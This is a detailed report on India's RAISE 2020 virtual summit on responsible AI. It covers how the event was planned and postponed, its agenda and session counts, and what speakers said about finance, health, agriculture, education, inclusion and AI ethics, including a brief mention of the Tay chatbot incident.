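# RAISE 2020: The Program, Sessions and Participants of India's Virtual Summit on Responsible AI

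## How the summit came about and how its five days were organized

RAISE 2020, short for "Responsible AI for Social Empowerment", was a virtual summit on artificial intelligence that the Indian government held from 5 to 9 October 2020. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organized it with NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened it on the first evening, and four days of online panels, talks and interviews followed. The official announcement, preserved in the Embassy of India in Cairo's *RAISE- 2020 Summit* (2020), said the summit was meant for exchanging ideas on using AI for "social transformation, inclusion and empowerment" in areas such as health care, agriculture, education and smart mobility.

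MeitY, the lead organizer, became a separate ministry in 2016, when the government broke up the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. It handles IT policy and the development of the electronics industry, according to IndiaAI's *How MeitY spearheaded India's AI ambitions in 2020*, an article on the government's AI portal. Abhishek Singh, the head of the ministry's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), explained the summit to the press and hosted several sessions. Ajay Prakash Sawhney, the ministry's secretary, and Amitabh Kant, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, also appear throughout the program.

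NITI Aayog wrote India's national AI strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All", and the organizers meant the summit to start putting it into practice. Waxman and Shanmugam, two policy directors at the chipmaker Intel, outlined the strategy in a blog post before the event. It aimed to apply AI to pressing social problems in health care, education, agriculture, smart cities and smart mobility, to build the research and technology needed to do so, and to address challenges that AI poses in every country, including responsible AI. The plan included International Centers for Transformative AI, which would connect research with application. Intel was the lead industry partner in the model center, so the company had a stake in the policy its staff were praising. Still, their outline agrees with the government's notices for the summit, which mentioned both inclusive development and a forecast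 that AI could add up to $957 billion to the Indian economy by 2035.

"Responsible AI" generally means developing and using AI under principles such as fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. A government release, published by India Education Diary as *PM Narendra Modi to inaugurate the summit ‘Responsible AI for Social Empowerment’*, describes it more briefly as "trustworthy and non-discriminatory". At a press briefing reported by IndiaAI, Singh explained the summit's name by presenting responsible AI as a means of empowerment, saying "we want to leverage responsible AI practices for enabling the masses".

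### From New Delhi in April to the internet in October

Planning began at least ten months before the event. In December 2019, Nivruti Rai, the head of Intel India, previewed the government's plans on a visit to Duke University in the United States. Waxman and Shanmugam, who describe the visit, expected an "invitation-only" meeting of leaders in New Delhi on 11 and 12 April 2020.

The government then announced the summit on 26 February, the day it consulted industry at MeitY. Sawhney chaired the meeting, and four business associations took part, as did companies including Intel, Oracle, Hewlett Packard and Reliance Industries (NeGD, 2020). At the meeting, the government also launched a start-up contest and the event's website. In its notice, NeGD named industry and academia as partners but did not mention NITI Aayog, which is listed as joint organizer in the September announcements.

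NeGD gave the dates as 10 to 12 April and called RAISE a three-day event. Journals of India's *RAISE 2020* (2020), a digest of a government release, gives 11 and 12 April, as does Intel's post. Most likely, some writers counted a preliminary day for start-ups and others did not. IndiaAI's report of the announcement supports this, since it describes a "two-day" summit but lists three dates. The reported dates differed by a day again after the organizers moved the event to the autumn. Electronics For You's *Coronavirus* gives 4 to 6 October, still in Delhi, while Gadgets 360's *India's First Ever AI Summit RAISE 2020 Postponed Due to Coronavirus* gives 5 and 6 October.

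The organizers said the pandemic caused that first change. LatestLY's *India's RAISE 2020 Artificial Intelligence Summit Delayed Due to Coronavirus Pandemic* dates the government's announcement of the postponement to Friday 20 March, three weeks before the earliest of the April dates. Singh called it "a public health measure for containment and mitigation" of the outbreak. Other technology events were also being disrupted. Communications Today noted that Google, Facebook and Apple had moved their developer conferences online, and that the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona would not take place.

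The reason for the second change, from a meeting in Delhi to a virtual one, is less well documented. The earliest notice of the new format is the Embassy of India in Cairo's release of 24 September, *Prime Minister Narendra Modi to inaugurate the summit* (2020). It announces a "Mega Virtual Summit" on 5 to 9 October but gives no reason for holding it online. The pandemic is the obvious explanation, but for this change it is an inference.

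Registration was open to the public before the summit moved online. When Singh announced the postponement in March, with the event still due to take place in Delhi, he said that registrations were "open for all participants" and that the process would not change. Intel described the summit as "invitation-only", so either the organizers had dropped that restriction by then or it had applied only to part of the event. The virtual format removed the limit of venue capacity, and Indian embassies advertised the summit abroad. The Embassy of India in Sofia's *RAISE 2020* (2020), for example, carried a public registration link. MeitY later counted more than 79,000 registered users in a review reposted as Indian Bureaucracy's *Year End Review 2020*.

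The delay also changed what there was to discuss. One October session covered the use of AI in preparing for pandemics. Another covered the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that India joined as a founding member in June 2020, two months after the summit's original dates. India Education Diary's *Renowned experts from MIT, Google Research India, IBM India & South Asia* lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and Singapore among GPAI's other founders.

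### The agenda

The official agenda on IndiaAI describes the summit as upcoming, so it records a plan. Its overview page lists five themes: Empowering 1 Billion+, Responsible AI, Ecosystem Development, Collaboration, and Data. It also lists thirteen subject areas: inclusion, fintech, agriculture, health, education, skilling, data, ecosystem, ethical AI, governance, infrastructure, research and smart cities. In September, Sawhney had given a somewhat different list of ten "tracks". It included mobility and the future of work, which are not among the thirteen areas but do appear in the timetable.

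The five themes, listed on the same page as the five dates, ran across the week rather than each having its own day. Sessions with "responsible AI" in their titles fall on 6, 7 and 8 October, and sessions with "data" in their titles fall on every day from 6 to 9 October.

The first evening consisted of the inauguration, scheduled for about 45 minutes, and an hour-long "tech talk" on the way forward for AI. From 6 October, the timetable ran from 10:30 am to 9 pm Indian time and used three labels for events. "Sessions" and "parallel sessions" were panels or presentations, generally in two-hour slots, and parallel sessions could overlap with others. "Fireside chats" were conversations between two named guests, in a half-hour slot at 4:30 pm. The table lists the contents of each day, with some titles shortened.

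| Date | Sessions and parallel sessions | Fireside chats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Inauguration; tech talk, "Transforming the world using Artificial Intelligence" | None |
| 6 October | Inclusive AI; financial services; start-up pitch fest; maps for societal impact; voice-enabled AI and language barriers; education and awareness for responsible AI; regulations for responsible AI | Public digital platforms |
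| 7 October | Connected healthcare; innovation in healthcare; agricultural supply chains; skills for the workforce; shaping young minds; AI research from lab to market; research for responsible AI; explainable AI; vision for GPAI; unlocking data; AI for growth; a platform for digital nomads; MeitY's AI showcases | Keeping humans at the center |
| 8 October | Telangana's use of AI for development; future of work; infrastructure for innovation; research on big societal problems; "AI for All" partnerships; AI for learning; data for responsible AI; ethics by design; collaboration on data-driven research | Responsible AI by design; economic opportunity for India; e-marketplaces |
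| 9 October | Pandemic preparedness; AI governance and institutions; smart cities and mobility; from data-rich to data-intelligent countries; data consent; government's role in enabling AI; Tamil Nadu's use of AI in governance; Karnataka's AI initiatives; roadmap for AI; closing session | A culture of AI makers; future of entrepreneurship |

The summit's publicity emphasized health care, agriculture, education and smart mobility. The timetable had about seven sessions on these fields: three on health (including the pandemic session), two on education, one on agriculture, and one on mobility and smart cities. Five sessions and a fireside chat had "responsible AI" in their titles. Much of the remaining time went to what is needed to build AI, such as data, skills, research, computing infrastructure and the work of governments.

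The summit's organizers and their government partners also exhibited their own work. The Indian states of Telangana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka had slots to present theirs, and MeitY had one for its projects.

Nobody could have followed the whole program live, because many sessions ran in parallel. The agenda for 7 October has thirteen sessions in five two-hour slots. A viewer online all day could have watched five sessions in full, along with the fireside chat.

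The agenda has no slot for negotiating or adopting a document, although the summit's stated aims included one. In *Virtual Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Social Empowerment (RAISE 2020)* (2020), the Embassy of India in Bogotá said the event would "launch an action roadmap" and work toward a joint plan among countries. Modi also referred to an "Action Roadmap for Responsible AI" that would come out of the discussions, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *India to become global hub for Artificial Intelligence*. The nearest item is the roadmap session of 9 October, in which an editor from DD News, the public broadcaster's news channel, hosted a discussion with Kant, Sawhney and a computer scientist from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi.

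Other sources confirm much of the plan. The government's release on the last day, in Indian Bureaucracy's *DAY 5- RAISE 2020*, describes nine of the twelve items listed for 9 October, including the Tamil Nadu and Karnataka presentations and both fireside chats. Pandey (2020), in *DG, NIC addressed the Responsible AI for Social Empowerment (RAISE 2020)*, reports the "AI for All" partnerships session of 8 October. But the plan was not entirely fixed. The September release advertised a discussion on "The Impetus that Innovation Places on Digitisation", but no session in the agenda has that title. A talk on brain-inspired AI by Kaushik Roy of Purdue University, announced for 7 October, is also missing from the agenda.

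### How many sessions there were

The official sources give different totals. The agenda's overview lists the following numbers for the four full days, which match the titles in the timetable.

| Date | Sessions | Parallel sessions | Fireside chats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 October | 1 | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| 8 October | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| 9 October | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
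| All four days | 6 | 33 | 7 | 46 |

The inauguration and the tech talk of 5 October bring the total to 48. IndiaAI's later article on MeitY's year lists the same number of sessions and says they lasted 85 hours, which is close to the total in the timetable. Thirty-seven of the items are panels or presentations in two-hour slots, which makes 74 hours. The pitch fest appears to have had the only four-hour slot, the seven fireside chats total three and a half hours, and the closing session was scheduled to last an hour and 25 minutes. With 45 minutes for the inauguration and an hour for the tech talk, the sum is 84 hours and 40 minutes. The close match suggests that IndiaAI's figure came from the timetable and so measures the hours planned rather than the hours broadcast.

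*RAISE 2020* (2020), in the weekly magazine Organiser, reprinted the release on the inauguration, which announced 45 sessions rather than the 46. The release does not explain its count. It may leave out one item, such as the closing session or the pitch fest, or it may reflect an earlier version of the program.

The session counts for 6 October are harder to reconcile. The agenda lists eight items, but the release issued after that day, in India Education Diary's *Experts discuss advancements in AI, its role in driving social impact*, refers to "10 sessions". It describes only six: financial services, inclusive AI, the fireside chat, the start-up showcase, and the two sessions on responsible AI. The other two in the agenda, on maps and on voice-enabled AI, also appear in the line-up the government announced beforehand. Adding the inauguration and the tech talk would make ten, but those took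 place the evening before, and the release puts all ten on the second day.

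## What was said about health, agriculture, education, mobility, finance and inclusion

Speakers at RAISE described AI systems already in use, systems under development and hopes for the future, often within a single session. The government's daily releases did not distinguish between them and gave most speakers only a sentence or two. Some sessions have no reported remarks, only a list of announced speakers or a title in the agenda. The table covers the main sessions on the six subjects, with some titles shortened.

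| Subject | Session | Date | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Data and AI powered financial services | 6 October | Reported remarks |
| Inclusion | Towards inclusive AI | 6 October | Reported remarks |
| Inclusion | Voice-enabled AI and language barriers | 6 October | Announced speaker |
| Health | Connected healthcare | 7 October | Announced speakers |
| Health | Innovation in healthcare through AI | 7 October | Title |
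| Health | AI for pandemic preparedness | 9 October | Reported remarks |
| Agriculture | Public digital platforms (fireside chat) | 6 October | Reported remarks |
| Agriculture | Agricultural supply chain | 7 October | Title |
| Education | Shaping young minds with AI | 7 October | Reported remarks |
| Education | Skills for an AI-ready workforce | 7 October | Announced speakers |
| Education | Leveraging AI for learning | 8 October | Title |
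| Mobility | Maps for societal impact | 6 October | Announced speakers |
| Mobility | Data and AI in smart cities and mobility | 9 October | Title |

### Finance

Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of the IT company Infosys, gave the keynote in the financial services session. Pai expected AI to change how companies are built and called this "the opportunity to capture", according to the release in India Education Diary. "AI-first businesses are becoming monopolies," Pai said. In the published remarks, Pai did not discuss what monopolies would mean for customers, although the session was about widening access to finance.

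Dilip Asbe, head of the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main retail payment systems, said financial services had always been "rule-based". Institutions were now using AI as "Decision Making Support", Asbe said, which sped up their work. Under a fixed rule, a lender might reject every applicant below a certain income. A decision-support model would use many pieces of data to give a loan officer an estimate, and the officer would still decide.

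Asbe also said that AI was playing a "catalytic role" in financial inclusion, which means bringing people without bank accounts or credit into the financial system. The release names no bank and has no figures for faster approvals or new customers. Asbe's remarks are weak evidence that AI was widening access, because a lender can speed up its decisions and still turn away the same people.

Vivek Raghavan of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) described the session's most specific plan. UIDAI issues Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Raghavan said that UIDAI was developing a face authentication system for all Aadhaar holders that would work on smartphones. Financial companies could use it in their own services. Such systems generally compare a new image of a face with the one on file and accept the person if the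 two are similar enough.

Raghavan wanted the system to be "extremely secure", but the release includes no error rates or launch date. A false match could let an impostor into someone's account, and a false rejection could lock out the owner. The plan also depended on smartphones, which many people outside the financial system did not have. More generally, Raghavan advised developers to use open-source infrastructure, design for a very large number of users, and fit new AI tools into India's existing digital systems.

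T. Rabi Sankar of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, turned to the data that such systems need and set out four requirements:

- Organizations should obtain data legally, efficiently and transparently.
- They should protect its integrity, privacy and confidentiality.
- Access to the data should be responsible and accountable.
- There should be "an organized data monetization framework", or agreed rules for earning money from data.

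A company that profits from data has a reason to collect and share more of it, which can conflict with its duty to keep the data private. In the published remarks, Sankar does not explain how to resolve this conflict or indicate that the central bank was about to turn the four points into regulations.

India Education Diary's advance notice for 7 October lists executives from the State Bank of India and Federal Bank in the session on AI for growth, but does not include their planned topics.

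### Inclusion

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, organized the all-women panel on inclusive AI. Anita Bhatia, its deputy executive director, said that only 22% of AI professionals worldwide were women and that men dominated AI research "almost entirely". The release gives no source or year for the figure. Bhatia also said that the pandemic had moved more of life online, which made digital inclusion more urgent.

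Bhatia's figure concerns the people who build AI, but the other panelists spoke more about the people who use it. Shakuntala Doley Gamlin, the top civil servant in the government's department for people with disabilities, argued that designing for disabled people helps everyone, because a disability can be "permanent, temporary or situational". Captions, for example, help deaf viewers and also anyone watching a video in a noisy room.

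Jenny Lay-Flurrie, Microsoft's chief accessibility officer, gave two examples of existing tools: automatic captioning and accessibility checkers, which look for features of a document that disabled readers may find hard to use. Microsoft includes both in its own software. Jacqueline Kernot, a partner at the consulting firm Ernst & Young, asked for young people to have access to technology too, but the release contains no specific proposal.

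A separate session the same day covered language. Raj Reddy, a computer scientist and pioneer of speech recognition, was due to lead it, according to *RAISE 2020* (2020), a report on the announced program by the business site domain-b. Reddy had also discussed language at the opening the evening before, and IndiaAI's *We should develop Indian language Alexas and task-specific spoken language apps* reports his main points.

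Reddy proposed using speech-to-speech translation, in which software recognizes speech in one language, translates it and speaks the result in another. People who cannot read could then shop, bank and pay bills online by talking to an assistant. Reddy estimated that each language would need 100,000 hours of recorded speech and 100 million words of text. At that rate, the 22 languages listed in India's constitution would need 2.2 million hours of speech.

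Reddy said that to reach this goal, people would first need digital skills and fast fiber connections, and that government, industry and universities would have to build the datasets and translation systems together. Some of these conditions are hardest to meet for the people the assistants were supposed to help, since someone who cannot read is also likely to have had little chance to learn digital skills.

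Speakers at the 8 October session on "AI for All" partnerships said more about systems in use. Neeta Verma, head of the National Informatics Centre (NIC), which builds and runs government IT systems, described two, according to Pandey in the center's own magazine. One checks photographs that people submit with subsidy applications under the Swachh Bharat Mission, a national sanitation campaign. It helps applicants send the right kind of picture, with its location attached, so that officials reject fewer applications and the money arrives on time.

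The other system verifies pensioners for the state government of Meghalaya. Pensioners in India must regularly prove that they are still alive to keep receiving payments, and traveling to an office can be difficult for elderly people. Pandey calls the application "a boon for senior citizens" but does not describe how it works, how many people used it or how often it failed to recognize someone. A pensioner whom the system wrongly rejects could lose income.

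These two uses are modest compared with Reddy's vision of voice assistants in every language, but they address a specific obstacle to payment, and both were running by October 2020.

### Health

The pandemic session on 9 October brought together two hospital groups and the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's medical research body. Devi Prasad Shetty, chairman of the Narayana hospital group, said that AI-based software could help health workers cope with the pandemic. His most concrete advice was that hospitals should make care safer and cheaper by replacing "pen and paper" with mobile devices for doctors, nurses and technicians. This step would have to come before most uses of AI, because software cannot learn from records that exist only on paper. Shetty also wanted hospitals to work with robotics start-ups and with companies that monitor patients remotely.

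Arvind Sivaramakrishnan, chief information officer of Apollo Hospitals, urged hospitals to "act fast in adopting AI" and to collect the right data at the right time. The release in Indian Bureaucracy mentions no AI system in use at either hospital group, so both executives' remarks are best read as recommendations.

Harpreet Singh, who led ICMR's work on biomedical informatics, said ICMR was using AI to expand COVID-19 testing quickly. The release does not explain how the AI helped. It could have forecast demand, directed samples to laboratories or processed results, and each use would need different evidence to show that it worked.

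The release adds that AI was predicting the "mortality rate with high accuracy", but it gives no accuracy figures and leaves the task unclear. A model might estimate which hospital patients are likely to die, so that doctors can treat them sooner, or it might forecast deaths across a population. Kunwar Arpit Singh (2020), in an overview for the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, quotes the sentence directly from Harpreet Singh, but in the release it has no quotation marks or named speaker.

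The most detailed medical claims came from an AI showcase that NASSCOM, the trade association of India's IT industry, helped organize for the summit. One exhibitor was Radical Health, a start-up whose software examines a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for signs of disease. Diabetes and high blood pressure damage small blood vessels, which a camera can photograph in the retina without surgery.

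NASSCOM's *MeitY RAISE 2020 AI Showcase* (2020) reports that the company had screened more than 200,000 people in eight districts of Maharashtra in ten months and referred over 25,000 of them for further examination of conditions they had not known about. The article does not give the number of referrals that led to a confirmed diagnosis, so readers cannot tell how many people the screening helped and how many it sent for unnecessary tests.

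NASSCOM also says the software detects "hundreds of diseases" with 98% accuracy. A single accuracy figure for so many diseases means little. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy will be 98% accurate while missing every case. A useful evaluation would report, for each disease, the share of people with it the software detected and the share of people without it the software wrongly flagged.

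In Mumbai, Radical Health screened COVID-19 patients for other illnesses that made the infection more dangerous. NASSCOM reports that in the first three weeks this led to more intensive care for 2,792 patients and 223 referrals to intensive care units. Of the patients referred early, 4% died, compared with a rate "in the high twenties" for other intensive care referrals. The article does not show that the two groups were equally ill. Patients referred early because of a risk factor may well be healthier than those who enter intensive care because their condition is already deteriorating. NASSCOM had also supported Radical Health through its start-up incubator, so it had an interest in the company's success.

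The two main health sessions on 7 October were on connected healthcare and innovation in healthcare. The first was about "last mile access", or bringing care to people existing services do not reach. Sunil Wadhwani, a founder of the nonprofit Wadhwani AI, was due to speak with Indu Bhushan, the head of the National Health Authority, Amandeep Gill of the research collaboration I-DAIR, and Sanjay Padhi of Amazon's cloud business. IndiaAI's agenda gives only the title of the second session and lists no speakers.

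Some slides from one health talk that day survive in a later presentation for the International Telecommunication Union by Sethi, a medical AI researcher in Delhi. They are marked "RAISE 2020, October 7, 2020", and one is headed "WashKaro Engine". The slides do not name the session in which Sethi first used them.

### Agriculture

Farming employed about 49% of India's workers but produced only 16% of its economic output, according to IndiaAI's *AI for the farmer*, published soon after the summit. Gains in farm productivity could therefore raise the incomes of a very large number of people. The agenda lists no speakers for the farming session, on building a "future ready" agricultural supply chain, and the advance notice for 7 October does not mention it. Most of what participants are known to have said about farming comes from a fireside chat on 6 October.

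In that chat, Sawhney, MeitY's secretary, spoke with Noshir Kaka, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. J. Satyanarayana of the World Economic Forum moderated. Kaka said that India was perhaps the only country where AI offered as much in agriculture as in banking. He also forecast that AI and data could deliver 10% of India's "USD 10 trillion economy aspiration", or $500 billion over four to five years, according to the release.

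The figures are inconsistent, since 10% of $10 trillion is $1 trillion, not $500 billion. Kaka, or whoever wrote the release, probably meant a $5 trillion economy, which the government was then aiming to reach by 2024–25. That date also fits the four-to-five-year period. Either way, the forecast covers the whole economy, and the release does not give farming's share.

Sawhney replied that the government was in the "advanced stages" of preparing the blueprint for a digital platform for agriculture. In the published remarks, he did not name the platform or describe its design. The closest match among the government's later projects is AgriStack, a digital platform that connects farmers with services. According to Jha (2025), an official at the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, its three main databases record farmers, the plots linked to each farmer, and the crops farmers have sown. Together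 they could let a service adjust its advice to a particular field and crop.

The government has since begun to add AI to this base. Its 2026–27 budget proposed Bharat-VISTAAR, a multilingual AI tool that would draw on AgriStack and the research council's farming guidance, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB). In February 2026, Devesh Chaturvedi of the agriculture ministry said the tool gave farmers weather advice, crop guidance, market information and access to government programs in one place, as Digital Watch's *AI for agriculture Scaling Intelegence for food and climate resiliance* (2026) reports. If AgriStack is the platform Sawhney meant, the plan went ahead, but an AI service of this kind came more than five years after the blueprint.

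Some farming uses of AI were already under way in 2020. IndiaAI's article describes a project by government and industry to predict crop yields in ten poorer districts across seven states. The system uses satellite data, soil tests, weather forecasts, and measurements of soil moisture and temperature to estimate the harvest and warn farmers of pests or disease. The article does not compare the system's predictions with actual harvests.

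The same article mentions a start-up that used satellite data to assess crop damage and calculate compensation with "reasonably high accuracy". The idea has since spread to the national crop insurance program. The PIB's 2026 paper lists several AI-enabled tools in the program and credits them with making it faster and more transparent.

### Education

IndiaAI's report on "Shaping young minds with AI", *Top six innovative ideas in AI education*, covers six speakers. One of them, Roger Schank, the head of the education company Socratic Arts, called the usual system of standard lessons and tests obsolete. He argued that students "learn by doing", and that AI could help by fitting education to each student's interests.

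David Kenny, the head of the audience-research company Nielsen, noted that Indians spend many hours on their phones. Companies such as Nielsen use AI to study how people spend that time. Kenny suggested using this knowledge to offer educational material at the right moments, with entertainment to help people remember it. The approach would borrow advertising methods and require detailed tracking of what people do on their devices. IndiaAI does not report any discussion of privacy, or of whether the material would be aimed at children.

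Anthony Salcito, who led Microsoft's education business, responded to teachers' fears that technology would reduce their role by saying that digital learning enhances it, because teachers inspire and coach their students. Salcito also wanted learning to be "in the hands of individuals and not institutions". The two statements are compatible only if teachers can keep their role while schools lose some of theirs, and the report does not discuss how that would work.

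Other speakers focused more on what young people should learn. Aditi Avasthi, the founder of the learning company Embibe, wanted more emphasis on problem solving and coding, and affordable tools for teaching them. Mala Sharma of Adobe said that easy-to-use software could open creative work to more people. Vishal Sikka, the founder of the AI company Vianai Systems, told young Indians that they were well placed to invent with AI because India is strong in software and values education.

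None of the reported remarks includes evidence that AI improved students' results. Several speakers also had products to sell in the field they discussed, and Avasthi's company won an education prize in the summit's start-up contest. IndiaAI's article links to a recording of the session, which may contain details missing from the article's short summary.

In his opening speech, Modi said that more than 11,000 school students had completed the basic course of "Responsible AI for Youth", a program launched that April, and that some were now building AI projects (One News Page, *RAISE 2020 Big role of AI in empowering*, 2020). This was the only figure for an education program in the reported remarks, and it does not measure what the students learned. The program taught students about AI, whereas Schank and Kenny wanted to use AI to teach other subjects. Modi also said that a National Educational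 Technology Forum, then being set up, would create a unit to improve digital infrastructure and teaching materials.

The session on AI skills for adult workers was due to include Rohini Srivathsa and Laura Longcore of Microsoft, and Kirti Seth, who led NASSCOM's Future Skills training program. The agenda lists no speakers for "Leveraging AI for learning" on 8 October.

### Mobility

Smart mobility is the least documented of the four fields in the summit's publicity. The release issued on the last day does not mention the session on smart cities and mobility.

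The announced speakers for the 6 October session "Unlocking Maps for Societal Impact" were Lalitesh Katragadda, founder of Indihood, and Rohan Verma, head of the digital mapping company MapmyIndia. The title suggests a broader subject than transport, since health services and disaster relief also depend on good maps.

NASSCOM invited companies working on smart mobility, health and manufacturing to its showcase. Its article lists Radical Health and two other exhibitors, Peer Robotics and Veda Labs, but doesn't give the field of either.

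Modi's opening speech is therefore the main statement on the subject. Modi hoped AI would play a role in "reducing traffic jams", improving sewage systems and strengthening disaster management, but did not name a city, project or date for any of these in the reported remarks.

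## What speakers meant by responsible AI

Speakers at RAISE used "responsible AI" to mean values that AI should respect, practices that developers should adopt, and rules that governments should enforce. Most of the reported proposals concern values and practices, and few concern rules, even though the summit had a session on regulation.

### Modi's opening address

Modi's speech on 5 October was mostly about uses for AI, with only a few sentences on its risks (Embassy of India, Cairo, *Text of PM's address at the inauguration*, 2020). He said it was a "collective responsibility to ensure trust in how AI is used". He added that this trust depended on "algorithm transparency" and that accountability was "equally important".

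Modi did not define transparency or accountability. Transparency can mean telling people that software helped make a decision about them, publishing how the software works, or explaining a particular result. A bank could tell customers that a program had rejected their loan applications without explaining why. Accountability requires someone to answer for mistakes, but Modi did not say whether this should be the developer, the organization using the system or a public authority. The Quint's *Need Transparency, Accountability of Algorithms* (2020), a news report on the speech, added that most proprietary algorithms are "blackboxes with little accountability".

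Modi also called for protection against the use of AI as a weapon by "non-state actors", a term that includes terrorist groups. He did not extend the warning to governments, whose armies and police forces also use AI.

In his speech, Modi suggested that parents, teachers and friends observe every child until adulthood and keep a record. A system could then produce "an analytic report on the aptitude of each child", which would help young people find suitable work. Modi called this "human resource mapping" and expected governments and businesses to benefit too. He did not say who would hold the records, whether families could refuse, or how an adult could challenge a teacher's judgment from years earlier.

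### Principles

The best-known list of principles at the summit was Microsoft's. According to IndiaAI, Rohini Srivathsa, the chief technology officer of Microsoft India, presented it on 6 October in the session on education and awareness. The six principles were fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. She wanted governments, universities and the wider public to help decide "what computers should do, not what they can do".

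Principles like these can conflict. A bank checking whether its lending system treats a religious minority unfairly, for example, may need to know its customers' religion, which many customers would prefer to keep private. The six principles do not determine whether fairness or privacy should come first. Srivathsa said Microsoft was putting the principles into practice under its chief executive, Satya Nadella, but IndiaAI's report does not mention any product the company changed or withdrew as a result.

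Rahul Sharma of Amazon's cloud business gave the keynote in the same session and named four requirements for the wide adoption of responsible AI:

- a culture of innovation supported by cloud technology
- well-chosen uses for AI, and help for start-ups
- open data in a form suitable for machine learning
- research and training

All four would help a country adopt AI, responsible or not, and would also create demand for the cloud services that Amazon sells.

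Other speakers emphasized personal and cultural values. Jassim Haji, president of the Artificial Intelligence Society in Bahrain, gave the keynote in the 8 October session on "ethics by design". According to IndiaAI, he said that the values of countries such as India and Bahrain were key to ethical AI, which ultimately depended on people's own standards. Will Griffin, chief ethics officer of the AI company Hypergiant, advised people to follow their "best personal ideals". Good character matters where no rule applies, but outsiders cannot inspect it, and well-meaning developers can still build a harmful system.

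Keshav Dhakad, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft India, gave an example of this from his own company. Microsoft had released a chatbot after a great deal of research. The chatbot could not tell good instructions from bad ones, and some users taught it abusive language. IndiaAI does not name the chatbot, but the description matches Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. Tay's designers had not intended it to insult anyone, but they had failed to prepare for users who wanted it to.

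### Practices inside organizations

Rahul Panicker, chief research and innovation officer at Wadhwani AI, compared responsible AI to wearing a seatbelt, a change in behavior that needs rules, tools and norms. The belt is the tool, the law requiring it is the rule, and the expectation that everyone will buckle up is the norm. Each part is weak by itself. A seatbelt law does little if cars don't have belts or people don't wear them.

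Panicker also described a four-phase process for evaluating AI systems. IndiaAI's report describes only the final phase, which Panicker considered the most crucial. In this phase, developers monitor a system after its release, for example by collecting user feedback, and so "take responsibility for the consequences of their creation". Monitoring can catch failures that earlier tests miss. A program that reads X-rays well in the hospital where its developers trained it may do worse in a clinic with older equipment or different patients, and Tay's problems appeared only when the public began talking to it.

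Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, said that AI developers should source data ethically, obtain consent from the people who share it, and make sure it is clean and fair. Those people should also receive "proper benefits", in IndiaAI's words. Two days earlier, Sankar of the central bank had called for rules on earning money from data but left open who should get the money. Dhar's proposal partly answers that question, but the report does not specify whether the people who supply data would receive cash, a free service or something else.

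Balaraman Ravindran, who headed an AI research center at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, proposed "ethical clearance" for most AI projects. Many countries already require this for medical research: before a study begins, a committee reviews the risks to participants and can demand changes or refuse permission. The value of such a review for AI would depend on who sat on the committee, who appointed its members, and whether it could stop a project. IndiaAI's summary does not cover these details.

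Arunima Sarkar of the World Economic Forum raised a case of gender bias in recruitment at a well-known organization, which IndiaAI does not name. Fernanda Viegas, a co-leader of Google's research group on people and AI, said that ethics should come first in "high stakes decisions". Panelists in the 6 October session had wanted poorer people to help design AI systems. Kay Firth-Butterfield, also of the World Economic Forum, similarly called for teams "as diverse as possible".

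The proposals from Panicker, Dhar and Ravindran came closest to being specific enough to check. An auditor could ask a company for its monitoring records, its consent forms or the approval for a particular project. But the reports include no minimum standard for any of these, no deadline, and no organization responsible for checking. A company could meet all three requirements on paper with a feedback button, a long consent form that users don't read, and a committee of its own managers.

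### Regulation and consent

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, addressed the session on regulation on 6 October. In the remarks included in the government's release, which India Education Diary reprinted, Smith praised India's national AI strategy and predicted that India would "almost inevitably" become an AI superpower by the middle of the century. These remarks don't mention regulation, though Smith may well have discussed it in the rest of the speech.

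Urvashi Aneja, founding director of the research group Tandem Research and moderator of the awareness panel, made the most direct call for tougher rules in the reported remarks. Aneja was concerned that social media algorithms amplify some content and create echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. Aneja wanted to hold these platforms to the same standards of journalism as traditional media. This would be difficult because newspaper editors choose what to print, while platforms automatically rank posts by millions of people. IndiaAI's report does not include details of how Aneja would adapt the standards.

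On 9 October, Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of Infosys, led a session on consent. He argued that strong consent frameworks would help innovation and said that India was "on par with developed economies when it comes to data consent mechanisms", according to Indian Bureaucracy.

This was wrong as a description of Indian law in October 2020. India had no general data protection act. The main protections came from the Information Technology Act and rules from 2011, which required companies to get consent before collecting sensitive data such as passwords, medical records and biometrics. The rules did not bind government bodies. The government had introduced a Personal Data Protection Bill in December 2019, but a parliamentary committee was still examining it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation had applied since 2018. It covered most public bodies as well as companies,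 let people withdraw their consent, and let independent regulators impose large fines.

Gopalakrishnan may have meant technical systems for giving consent, where India had a stronger case. Under rules the central bank issued in 2016, licensed companies called account aggregators can transfer a customer's financial records between institutions once the customer approves. The request must state its purpose and how long the permission lasts. Few developed countries had anything as systematic, although major Indian banks launched the service only in September 2021.

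Gopalakrishnan then said India had the "opportunity" to create a "simple, comprehensive framework for its data economy", which also implies that it did not yet have one. The government withdrew its bill in 2022, and Parliament passed a different one, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023.

### Cooperation between countries

Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, and Natalia Jimenez Lozano of the French IT company Atos gave the keynotes in the session on AI governance on 9 October. Both called for strong institutions to keep countries working together on AI. The release also quotes a speaker, apparently Verdier, as saying that the pandemic had shown how much AI could help and that governments, civil society and companies should therefore collaborate more. Verdier said transparency, accountability and protecting privacy were key to reliable AI. Experts from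 India, Japan, Singapore and Slovenia then presented developments in their countries.

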